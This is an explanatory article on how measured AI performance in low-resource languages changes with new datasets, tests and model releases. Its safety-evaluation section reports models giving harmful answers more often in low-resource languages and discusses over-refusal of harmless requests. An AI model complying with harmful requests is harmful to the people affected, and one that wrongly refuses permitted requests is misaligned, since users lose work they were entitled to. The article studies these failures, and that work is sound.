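# How new language datasets change measured AI performance, and what this means for safety evaluation

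## What does a score in a language measure, and when is it out of date?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The models behind today's chatbots work in dozens of languages, but far better in some than in others. Researchers measure these differences by testing a model in each language and publishing its scores. In a language with little digital text, such as Somali or Lao, one new collection of text or one corrected test can change a score within months. Safety evaluations, which check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, use the same kind of measurement, so a finding that a model is safe in Somali can also go out of date.

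### How a model learns a language

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single bytes (the units in which computers store characters). During training, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. No one programs in a grammar or a dictionary, so the model's ability in Amharic comes from the Amharic in its training data and whatever carries over from other languages.

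Much of that text comes from the web. mBERT, an early multilingual model, was trained on about 100 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in 104 languages, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). XLM-R was trained on 2.4 terabytes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. On 30 June 2026, W3Techs (2026) estimated that 49.7% of websites with a known language used English, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is over-represented in its archive, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. In early 2026 it also released a test for language identification software, which labels the language of a text. The test covers 109 languages. Developers who want more Somali text, for example, can only use the pages that their software identifies as Somali.

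### Accuracy, chrF++ and bits per byte

A test set is a fixed collection of items, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure a model. A benchmark is one or more test sets used to compare models. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right, which means little unless one knows what score guessing would give. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested models that had learned nothing, and they scored 22.95% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. This is the share of questions whose first option is correct, because the scoring program breaks ties in favour of the first option. The trained models in *TokSuite* (2025), which have different tokenizers, barely beat chance on the harder reading and reasoning tests in Turkish, Chinese and several other languages, so small gaps between their scores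 on those tests carry almost no information.

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the evaluator poses the question. An evaluator can show the options and compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, or show only the question and compare the probabilities of the full answers. Both methods are standard, so a published accuracy is incomplete unless the evaluator reports which one they used.

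For translation the usual score in low-resource languages is chrF++, which Popović (2017), in *chrF++*, introduced as an extension of her earlier chrF. It compares a model's translation with a human reference translation by counting shared runs of characters, up to six long, plus shared single words and word pairs. Precision (P) is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the model's output. After averaging each over the different lengths, the program combines them:

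chrF++ = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight, and programs report the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Counting characters helps with languages that have long words or are written without spaces. If the reference has the Swahili *nyumbani* ("at home") and the model writes *nyumba* ("house"), a word-matching score gives no credit, but chrF++ gives some for the six shared letters.

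In *LaoBench* (2025), three leading 2025 models scored between about 50 and 66 on translation, depending on the subject. Any two texts in the same alphabet share some letters, so even an unrelated sentence scores above zero. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (2026) computed this floor by pairing reference sentences with the wrong partners, and got 9.3 to 10.8 for its four Uralic languages. Every model translating into those languages scored below the floor, between 2.0 and 5.4. Where models do better, chrF++ can follow human judgement closely. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between chrF++ and human ratings of usability, but used only seven sets of translations.

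Accuracy tests and reference translations cost money to make, and many languages lack them. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covered 31 languages, but its test of general knowledge existed in only 4 of them and its test of logical inference in 13. Bits per byte needs nothing but ordinary text that the model has not seen. For a text of b bytes, cut into tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

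bits per byte = −(1/b) · Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Bits per byte counts one bit for a token the model gave a probability of one half and three bits for a token it gave one eighth, then divides the total by the number of bytes in the text. Lower is better, because it means the model gave the actual text a higher probability. Dividing by bytes corrects a fault of perplexity, an older measure that averages over tokens and so favors tokenizers that cut text into many easily predicted pieces. In *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026), a multilingual model scored better than a Telugu-only model on perplexity (39.70 against 42.34) but worse on bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). These figures imply that the multilingual model's tokenizer cut Telugu into about 12% more pieces than the Telugu-only model's did.

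Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many researchers call it independent. Untrained models should all get the same value, but their values differ with their vocabulary, so part of the Telugu gap may come from the tokenizers alone. A lower value also does not guarantee a more useful model. Across 85 versions of one network trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on a mathematics test, and that was the strongest of four such relationships. The measure is safest for tracking results in a single language on the same text with the same tokenizer.

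### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known classification. It sorts languages into six classes by how many Wikipedia pages they have, as a stand-in for raw text, and how many entries they have in two catalogues of labelled datasets, meaning data to which people have added answers, translations or other annotations. Some copies of the paper's table leave the number of languages in class 3 blank; that number comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

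| Class and nickname | Languages | Speakers | Examples | Situation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | Virtually no raw text |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | Some raw text, almost no labelled data |
| 2, Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish | A small set of labelled data |
| 3, Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew | Strong web presence, too little labelled data |
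| 4, Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 |
| 5, Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese | Dominant online, with heavy investment |

The number of people who speak a language does not determine how much data it has. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the dataset catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

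The classification uses counts from 2020, and a language's class may have changed since. *Natural language processing for African languages* argues that the amount of correctly identified text in Common Crawl is a better guide than Wikipedia, because developers now train on the wider web.

Nigatu and colleagues (2024) make a broader criticism in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*. They read 150 papers that used the label "low-resource" and found that it covered four kinds of scarcity. Some papers used it to mean political and economic disadvantage. Others meant a shortage of people (speakers, linguists, researchers) or of access to digital devices, or a lack of "artifacts" such as data, grammars and software. The fourth kind concerned how much say a community has over the technology built for its language. Languages in the same class can differ sharply in these respects. Cherokee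 and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Cherokee is endangered and has around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is used for teaching in schools, yet Cherokee has better digital support.

For interpreting scores, the important distinction within the "artifacts" group is between a shortage of training text and a shortage of labelled data. A shortage of training text limits a model's ability, while a shortage of labelled data can limit that ability and also prevents anyone from measuring it.

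### What a safety evaluation records

A safety evaluation in a language usually starts from a list of harmful requests, often translated from English. The evaluator sends them to the model, labels the answers and calculates two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The harmful response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share to which it gives a harmful answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%. For example, if a model gets 100 harmful requests in Somali, refuses 60, gives dangerous help with 25 and gives irrelevant replies to the other 15, its refusal rate is 60% and its harmful response rate is 25%. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) records separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it contained something harmful.

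Neither figure measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, so careful evaluators add it as a third. Without it, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) measured over-refusal with XSTest, a test built for the purpose. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately for the same reason. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, which is evidence against a general failure to follow instructions.

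Most studies label these answers with a judge model, a language model that scores the output of other models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used a judge to sort answers into three classes, and a native speaker among its authors checked a sample. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used the human label wherever it differed from the judge's.

### Four ways for a score to go out of date

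A score, whether for ability or for safety, therefore depends on the model version, the test version, the scoring tool and the date. The date matters because companies can change what they serve without changing its name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, warns of this in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance also notes that two providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, code and settings, number the versions of a test, and use the same grader throughout a comparison. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent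 practices as only beginning to emerge.

Suppose a developer's Lao translation score rises from 52 to 60 chrF++ between two releases. The new model may have learned more Lao, from new text or from better use of old text. The test's maintainers may have corrected faulty reference translations or replaced some sentences. Test sentences, or close copies or translations of them, may also have entered the training data (contamination), letting the model partly memorize the answers.

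The scoring tool may also have changed. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) compares three versions of chrF, the metric on which chrF++ is based. One pools the counts over the whole test, one averages the scores of single sentences, and one averages over 1,000 random resamples. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent change is a new judge model. Users get better translations only if the model has learned more Lao. In that case, the old 52 is still a fair baseline for the new 60, although it no longer describes the current model. If the test changed or leaked, or the scoring tool changed, the eight-point difference does not show how much Lao the model has learned.

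### Outdated and invalid results

An outdated result still describes the system that was tested. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 system that, when matching English sentences with their translations, had an error rate of 60.71% for Amharic and 7.8% for Arabic. The Amharic figure is out of date as a description of how well models handle the language in 2026.

An invalid result was never true of the thing it was meant to measure. A test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in score, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*. Rankings of languages by bits per byte fail this condition. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with the same content in translation, and found that the ranking by bits per byte followed the number of bytes each language needs for the same text, with a correlation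 of −0.94. Chinese came last, which reflects how few bytes its writing system needs rather than how well the models learned it. Adding up the bits for whole sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by length, removed most of the distortion.

An evaluator can update an outdated score by rerunning the test on the current model. If the test is invalid, rerunning it only produces another invalid score, so the evaluator has to change the measure, the test or the claim.

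## How fast do scores in low-resource languages change?

Evaluators have to rerun a test sooner in languages where models are improving faster. The most detailed evidence comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a study for RWS, a company that sells language services. It tested translation by 53 models, the oldest from May 2024 and the newest from June 2026. Over those 25 months, the average score in ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average in high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

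### How M-GATE scores a translation

M-GATE covers 30 languages, which Burkert and colleagues divided into three groups of ten based on their share of the pages in Common Crawl, their digital tools and their official status. The high-resource group includes German, Arabic and English, which has 41% of the pages. The low-resource group includes Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya and Fijian. It also includes Tagalog, despite its roughly 80 million speakers, because most of the Philippine web is in English. Burkert and colleagues used the 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues only as a secondary check. Khmer, which is in class 1 of that classification, is in M-GATE's middle group.

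The translation test uses 100 English sentences whose meaning is easily lost in another language. The model translates each sentence into a language such as Fijian, then translates its own output back into English in a separate request that does not show the original. Three judge models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) compare the two English sentences and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. If "raining cats and dogs" comes back as "raining heavily", the model can still get a 5. It loses marks if a sentence about two women no longer makes clear which of them did what. To get the final score, Burkert and colleagues average the three ratings, subtract 1 and divide by 4.

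The early low-resource average of 0.33 corresponds to a rating of about 2.3, where 2 means a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. The later average of 0.51 corresponds to about 3, which means the translation keeps the core meaning but loses something important. The best recent models reach about 0.74, or a rating of 4, which means a minor loss of detail. All these figures come from the harder half of the sentences, the 50 on which four strong recent models did worst, so they understate how well models translate ordinary text.

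The judges compare English with English, so rating a Fijian round trip requires no Fijian. To check the ratings, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips without seeing the judges' scores. The linguists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the judges' average ratings, both over the whole sample and for the low-resource languages alone. The judges agreed with one another more closely than the linguists did. They rated high-resource languages 0.29 points lower than the linguists did but showed no such difference for low-resource languages, so the real gap between high- and low-resource languages may be slightly wider than the judges' scores suggest.

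The linguists did not see the Fijian either. A clumsy translation that follows the English too closely could still match the original when translated back, and an error in the translation back into English could cancel out an error in the Fijian. Burkert and colleagues cite earlier research in which round-trip scores rose and fell with the quality of one-way translation, but a Fijian speaker might still find a text with a high M-GATE score unnatural.

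Burkert and colleagues ran all the models between March and July 2026 on the same sentences with the same judges, which rules out two of the causes of rising scores described in the previous section, a corrected test and a new scoring tool. Contamination is also unlikely. The sentences are private, and the researchers drafted them with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so older models cannot have trained on them. Some newer models may have had a chance to, because not every provider promises to keep test requests out of its training data.

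### Web text and translation scores

Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29, with Quechua (0.30) and Guarani (0.31) just above Fijian. Across the 29 languages other than English, the correlation between the translation score and the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86. The logarithm is needed because the shares differ by orders of magnitude, with German at about 6% of the pages and Fijian at about 0.0001%. Related languages tend to have similar amounts of text, which could inflate the correlation, but it was 0.86 within the Indo-European family and 0.84 outside it.

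Maltese is the clearest exception. It has only 0.003% of the pages, the same share as Kinyarwanda, but it scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese scores well because it is an official language of the European Union, whose institutions produce carefully translated text. A small amount of good parallel text may help far more than its share of the web implies. The correlation compares different languages at one time, so it cannot show how much a given language would gain from more data, which the next section covers.

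### How much of the rise is real?

Burkert and colleagues plotted each model's best result against its release date, with a trend line for each group of languages. Each point is a different model, so the lines compare newer models with older ones. Only three of the 53 models date from before 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Of these, only GPT-4o was a flagship, and the other two were cheaper models. The later set contains many flagships, which may explain part of the rise.

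High-resource scores also had little room to rise. The low-resource average gained 0.18, six times the high-resource gain of 0.03. Relative to the distance left to a perfect score, low-resource languages still improved faster, but by a much smaller margin. That distance shrank by 27% for low-resource languages (from 0.67 to 0.49) and by 17% for high-resource languages (from 0.18 to 0.15).

Reasoning modes also explain part of the rise. Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and turning this on raised the translation score in all 27 comparisons that Burkert and colleagues made, by 0.05 on average. The three models from 2024 have no such mode. Because the trend uses each model's best setting, some of the rise comes from newer models using more computation on each sentence, which doesn't necessarily mean they had learned more Fijian.

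The average of 0.05 also covers every language, and the effect of reasoning can be much larger in low-resource ones. Across the ten low-resource languages, the published scores for GPT-5.4 average 0.57 without reasoning and 0.74 at its high reasoning setting. For GPT-5.5, the average rises from 0.63 to 0.74.

The researchers work for a language services company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders cannot check the private sentences. The company might benefit from evidence that machines still need human checking, which is what Burkert and colleagues conclude about grammar. It has less to gain from evidence that machine translation is improving quickly, so its commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that trend.

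### OpenAI's models, release by release

Comparing models from one developer in the same mode removes much of this uncertainty. The table shows the M-GATE translation scores of OpenAI's main models without reasoning. The low-resource averages are calculated from the published scores for the ten languages.

| Model | Release | Low-resource average | Tigrinya | Dzongkha | Kinyarwanda | Tagalog | German |
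|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

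The low-resource average rose by 0.25 in 23 months without reasoning, so newer models do translate these languages better. But the improvement was very uneven. GPT-5.1 had the same average as GPT-4o, which is 18 months older, and then the average rose by about 0.16 in one month with GPT-5.2. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.1 in Tigrinya in November 2025 would have had a badly outdated result by late December.

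The gains were also uneven. Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, account for about half of the rise in the ten-language average. Kinyarwanda gained 0.08 and Tagalog 0.05. Each language's score comes from only 50 sentences, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The gains in Tigrinya and Dzongkha are far too large to be noise.

The table omits GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, because it reasons by default. At default settings, GPT-5 scored 0.58 in Tigrinya, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.12 three months later. Most of that drop probably reflects the lack of reasoning in GPT-5.1, since GPT-5.2 gained 0.09 in Tigrinya and GPT-5.4 gained 0.18 when Burkert and colleagues set reasoning to high. The drop is larger than either gain, however, so GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may also differ in their proficiency in Tigrinya.

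### OpenAI's own tests in African languages

Developers also publish scores by language, and these go back further than M-GATE's. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with outside researchers and speakers of the languages to build tests in five African languages. One test was a translation of ARC-Easy, which consists of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

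| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 62.1% | 83.5% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 28.8% | 58.5% | 75.4% |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 27.4% | 42.7% | 71.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 30.0% | 37.4% | 70.0% |
| Yoruba | 27.3% | 31.7% | 43.8% | 65.8% |

In Yoruba, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and GPT-4o got about two thirds of the questions right. OpenAI first released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so the score rose 34 points, more than doubling, in 14 months. Each OpenAI test set has around 500 questions, so the rise is far too large to be due to sampling error. The gap between English and Yoruba halved, from 58 points to 29. The Swahili score rose by only 3 points over the same period, because GPT-4 already did well in Swahili.

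GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, well below the score for random guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the later improvement in Amharic may therefore come from following the test's format. GPT-4o mini, released two months after GPT-4o, scored 37.4% in Northern Sotho, against 70.0% for the larger model. The result for a developer's flagship model is a poor guide to the performance of the cheaper version that many applications use.

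Progress looks slower in the next generation of models, at least on a test of knowledge. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, compares GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model on translated versions of MMLU. The thinking version of GPT-5 scored marginally higher than o3 in Yoruba and Swahili, and slightly lower in German, French and three other languages. The main version scored marginally lower than o3 in every language, but only the thinking version gives a like-for-like comparison, because OpenAI describes it as the successor to o3 and the main version as the successor to GPT-4o. GPT-5 and o3 are about four months apart, and MMLU tests knowledge more than command of Yoruba, so translation could have improved faster than these scores did.

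### Where progress was slow or absent

Some newer models score no better than older ones in low-resource languages. Mistral Medium 3.1, released in August 2025, averaged 0.19 across M-GATE's ten low-resource languages, and Mistral Medium 3.5, released eight months later, averaged 0.17. Both scored 0.01 in Fijian. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, matches GPT-4o in German (0.90 against 0.89), but it averaged 0.26 in the low-resource languages, while GPT-4o, which is two years older, averaged 0.38. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.03 in Tigrinya.

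Burkert and colleagues note that some developers invest in low-resource languages while others leave out data in those languages entirely. Their figures on tokenizers fit this explanation. For the languages that require the most tokens, such as Tigrinya and Khmer, the Mistral and Nvidia tokenizers use 10 to 13 times as many tokens per character as for English, while Google's uses at most 3.4 times as many. This does not prove that the tokenizers caused the low scores, since a developer who neglects a language when building a tokenizer may also neglect it when collecting training data.

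Scores can also stall at a company whose models do well. Anthropic released four Claude Opus models between November 2025 and May 2026, and their low-resource averages without reasoning were 0.57, 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses reasoning by default and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier Opus result with reasoning. Google's Pro models improved only slightly, from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 to 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro eight months later.

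Even the best models still score higher in some languages than in others. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.88 in Maltese, 0.67 in Kinyarwanda and 0.64 in Quechua. M-GATE excludes languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Such languages often lack the institutions that produce official text, so scores in them may not improve at the same speed as in M-GATE's ten languages.

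### Finding grammatical errors

In M-GATE's second test, models judge whether a sentence contains a mistake. For each language, three linguists wrote sentences designed to mislead models, and Burkert and colleagues selected 50 with an error and 50 without. One Fijian sentence uses *kana*, the form of "eat" that takes no object, instead of *kania*, "eat something". Three of the five models used to select sentences missed the error.

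The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses four counts: errors the model caught (TP), correct sentences it passed (TN), correct sentences it wrongly flagged (FP) and errors it missed (FN).

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about 0. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.36, and 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance. But the linguists had to find sentences that at least two of the five selection models got wrong, so low scores were to be expected. On a sample of errors not selected for difficulty, models that did badly on the main test scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

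The grammar scores cannot show whether low-resource languages are catching up, because each language is tested on different sentences. They can show change over time within one language. In Nepali, for example, newer models tend to do better. Part of that trend may come from how the linguists chose the sentences. They built the test around the mistakes of models that included GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025 or earlier, which will tend to make newer models look better.

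Translation and grammar scores can also move in opposite directions. When Burkert and colleagues switched on reasoning in Grok 4.20, a model from xAI, its translation score rose by 0.085 and its grammar score fell by 0.23. A model that gets better at translating Nepali may therefore not have improved at every other task in Nepali.

### How long does a score stay valid?

These rates of change allow a rough estimate of a score's period of validity, meaning the time for which it should stay within a stated tolerance:

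period of validity = tolerance / change per month

Suppose an evaluator can accept an error of 0.05 on M-GATE's translation scale, which is a fifth of a point on the judges' scale from 1 to 5. The low-resource average rose by 0.18 in 25 months, or about 0.007 a month. At that rate it rises by 0.05 in about 7 months, while the high-resource average takes about 42 months. The table adds the OpenAI models without reasoning, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5.

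| Translation scores | Rise | Months | Rise per month | Period of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average, all models | 0.03 | 25 | 0.001 | 42 months |
| Low-resource average, all models | 0.18 | 25 | 0.007 | 7 months |
| Low-resource average, OpenAI | 0.25 | 23 | 0.011 | 5 months |
| Kinyarwanda, OpenAI | 0.08 | 23 | 0.003 | 14 months |
| Tigrinya, OpenAI | 0.65 | 23 | 0.028 | 2 months |

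The high-resource period is the least certain. Burkert and colleagues give the averages to two decimal places, so the true rise could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, and the period from about 31 to 62 months. The period is long partly because the scores are already close to the top of the scale. The low-resource period depends more on what the evaluator counts as improvement. If reasoning modes account for 0.05 of the rise and the evaluator excludes it, the remaining 0.13 gives a period of about 10 months.

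The formula assumes that scores rise at a constant rate, but the scores of OpenAI's models did not. GPT-4o's Tigrinya score was within 0.07 of the score for GPT-5.1, which was released a year and a half later, although GPT-4.1 did somewhat better in between. GPT-5.2 then scored so much higher that GPT-4o's score became useless as a guide to the newest model. The period of validity is an average over such periods of little change and sudden jumps. It applies only when an old score is used as a guide to newer models.

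With those reservations, 7 months is a reasonable first guess when an evaluator has no more specific information about a low-resource language. The newest model in M-GATE's published results came out on 30 June 2026, so by this estimate its low-resource average will need replacing around the end of January 2027.

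## How does new training data raise a model's score in a language?

New text in Setswana, one of South Africa's official languages, improves a model only if the developer finds the text, recognises its language and gives it enough weight in training. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), published on 3 October, gives unusually detailed figures for the early steps. AfirkaLLM is a project by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory, to build datasets and models for 40 African languages. The laboratory has announced a second part that will give the training results, so for now the evidence on scores comes from other teams.

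### Finding the text

Common Crawl's software starts each monthly crawl from a list of "seed" domains and follows links from them, according to Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026). If nothing on the visited pages links to a Setswana news site, the site stays out of the archive. Volunteers can fix this by contributing addresses to the seed list. By September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions, which added more than 4,700 non-English addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

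The AfirkaLLM team ran its own campaign, in which 85 contributors from 19 countries supplied 700 web addresses in 34 languages. Common Crawl then collected 343,000 more pages in African languages in its late-2025 crawl than in the previous one. Setswana pages rose by 279%, pages in Sango (Central African Republic) by 259% and pages in Luganda (Uganda) by 160%. The campaign probably caused much of this growth, but the comparison has no control, and Common Crawl was also adding addresses from other volunteers. Even after the increase, African languages made up only 0.057% of the archive's pages.

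### Recognising the language

A better language-labelling tool can recover training text from an existing web archive without a new crawl. If the software labels a Hausa page as Arabic, anyone building a Hausa dataset will miss it. Common Crawl's labels cover only 28 African languages, so dataset builders also miss pages in all the others. Tessema, Kedia and Chung (2024) searched the entire Common Crawl archive for text in low-resource languages and got much larger datasets than earlier sources offered. Fine-tuning on this text made their models much better at predicting text in those languages.

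*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language-labelling tools fail on web text. More than 80 volunteers labelled text in languages they spoke, producing a test of 373,230 lines that Common Crawl released in early 2026. The researchers scored eight tools by F1, which gives equal weight to precision (the share of lines labelled Hausa that really are Hausa) and recall (the share of Hausa lines that the tool finds). GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on a test of professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on CommonLID, with both averages excluding languages it does not support. For many rare languages, Bible translations are the only text available for training such a tool, so it does worse on text such as forum posts.

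CommonLID may still overstate the tools' accuracy. Web text in rare languages is so sparse that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing tools, including GlotLID, to choose documents for the volunteers. The test therefore omits text that all of those tools miss.

Data Science for Social Impact reports that the biggest general-purpose AI models score about 24 points lower on CommonLID than specialised tools. The CommonLID paper reports a matching gap between GlotLID (90.6) and GPT-5 (66.6), but those scores are for African languages across all six of the paper's test sets, not CommonLID alone. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

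False labels do the most damage in the rarest languages. Averaged over 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly gave a language's label to 0.006% of the lines in other languages. Fijian makes up about 0.0001% of Common Crawl, so 10 million pages would include about 10 in Fijian. At an error rate of 0.006%, about 600 other pages would be wrongly labeled Fijian. The real number is probably lower, since much of the web is in English and other large languages that a tool seldom mistakes for Fijian, but even 60 false pages would outnumber the real ones.

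AfirkaLLM guards against this by accepting a page only if two tools, GlotLID and AfroLID, agree on its language. Of 892,000 shortlisted pages from the enlarged crawl, 109,062 passed. The rule must also be discarding some genuine text, because AfroLID is weak on web pages. It averaged 43.5 on CommonLID, even counting only the languages it supports.

### Filtering, balancing and training

Those 109,062 pages amount to less than 1% of AfirkaLLM's full collection, most of which comes from existing public datasets. The team gathered about 26.6 million documents, then removed roughly 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates. The remaining 16.5 million documents contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages.

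Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of these tokens, and 173 of the languages have fewer than a million tokens each. A model trained on the collection as it stands would get almost no text in most of the languages, so developers change the proportions. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing models to 20 African languages, capping each large language at about 1 billion tokens and repeating the text of the smaller ones. This cut Afrikaans from 5.3 billion tokens to 1.07 billion, while four passes over the 92 million Setswana tokens brought that language to 368 million. The ratio of Afrikaans to Setswana fell from 58:1 to 3:1, although repetition cannot teach the model Setswana words that are missing from the original text.

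The last step is usually continued pretraining, in which the developer trains an existing model further on the new mixture. This takes far less text than the original training, because much of what the model learned from other languages also applies to the target language.

### Why small additions matter most where little text exists

M-GATE's translation scores rise roughly with the logarithm of a language's share of the web. If D is the amount of text in a language, and a and b are constants, then

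score = a + b · log₁₀ D

Every tenfold increase in text adds the same amount, b, to the score. Going from 1 million words to 10 million raises the score as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion. So the value of an extra page is inversely proportional to the number of pages the language already has.

Two languages are enough for a rough estimate of b. German scored 0.88 with about 6% of Common Crawl's pages, and Fijian scored 0.29 with about 0.0001%:

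b = (0.88 − 0.29) / log₁₀(6 / 0.0001) = 0.59 / 4.78 ≈ 0.12

An increase of 279% multiplies the number of pages by about 3.8, and the base-10 logarithm of 3.8 is 0.58. The predicted gain is therefore 0.58 × 0.12, or about 0.07 on M-GATE's scale. A language with 100,000 pages would need 279,000 more to gain this much. Adding 279,000 pages to a language that already had 100 million would raise its score by less than 0.0002.

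For Setswana, 0.07 is almost certainly too high. The 279% is the growth from one crawl to the next. Large datasets pool many crawls and remove duplicates, so the total amount of Setswana text available to a developer grew by a much smaller percentage.

The estimate also assumes that adding text in one language would change its score as much as the difference between two languages suggests. But German also has far more professional translation than Fijian and many more paying customers, which gives developers a reason to work on it. If Fijian had as many web pages as German, part of the gap might remain. Maltese, the exception noted in the previous section, shows how much other factors can matter. The line through German and Fijian predicts a score of about 0.47 for Maltese based on its share of the pages, but its actual score is 0.74. On that line, a difference this large corresponds to more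 than two tenfold increases in text. A language's share of Common Crawl also depends on the automatic labels, which are least reliable for the languages with the smallest shares.

A direct test of the logarithmic relationship would be to train copies of one model on increasing amounts of text in a single language. The experiments below mostly compare training with some new text to training with none. They show whether new text causes a gain, but they cannot confirm that the gain is logarithmic.

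### The same model before and after new data

In *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft adapted Google's Gemma 3 models to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. Yu and colleagues adapted Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. All of these models are open, so anyone can download them and train them further. The table shows average scores out of 100 for base models, before any fine-tuning to follow instructions.

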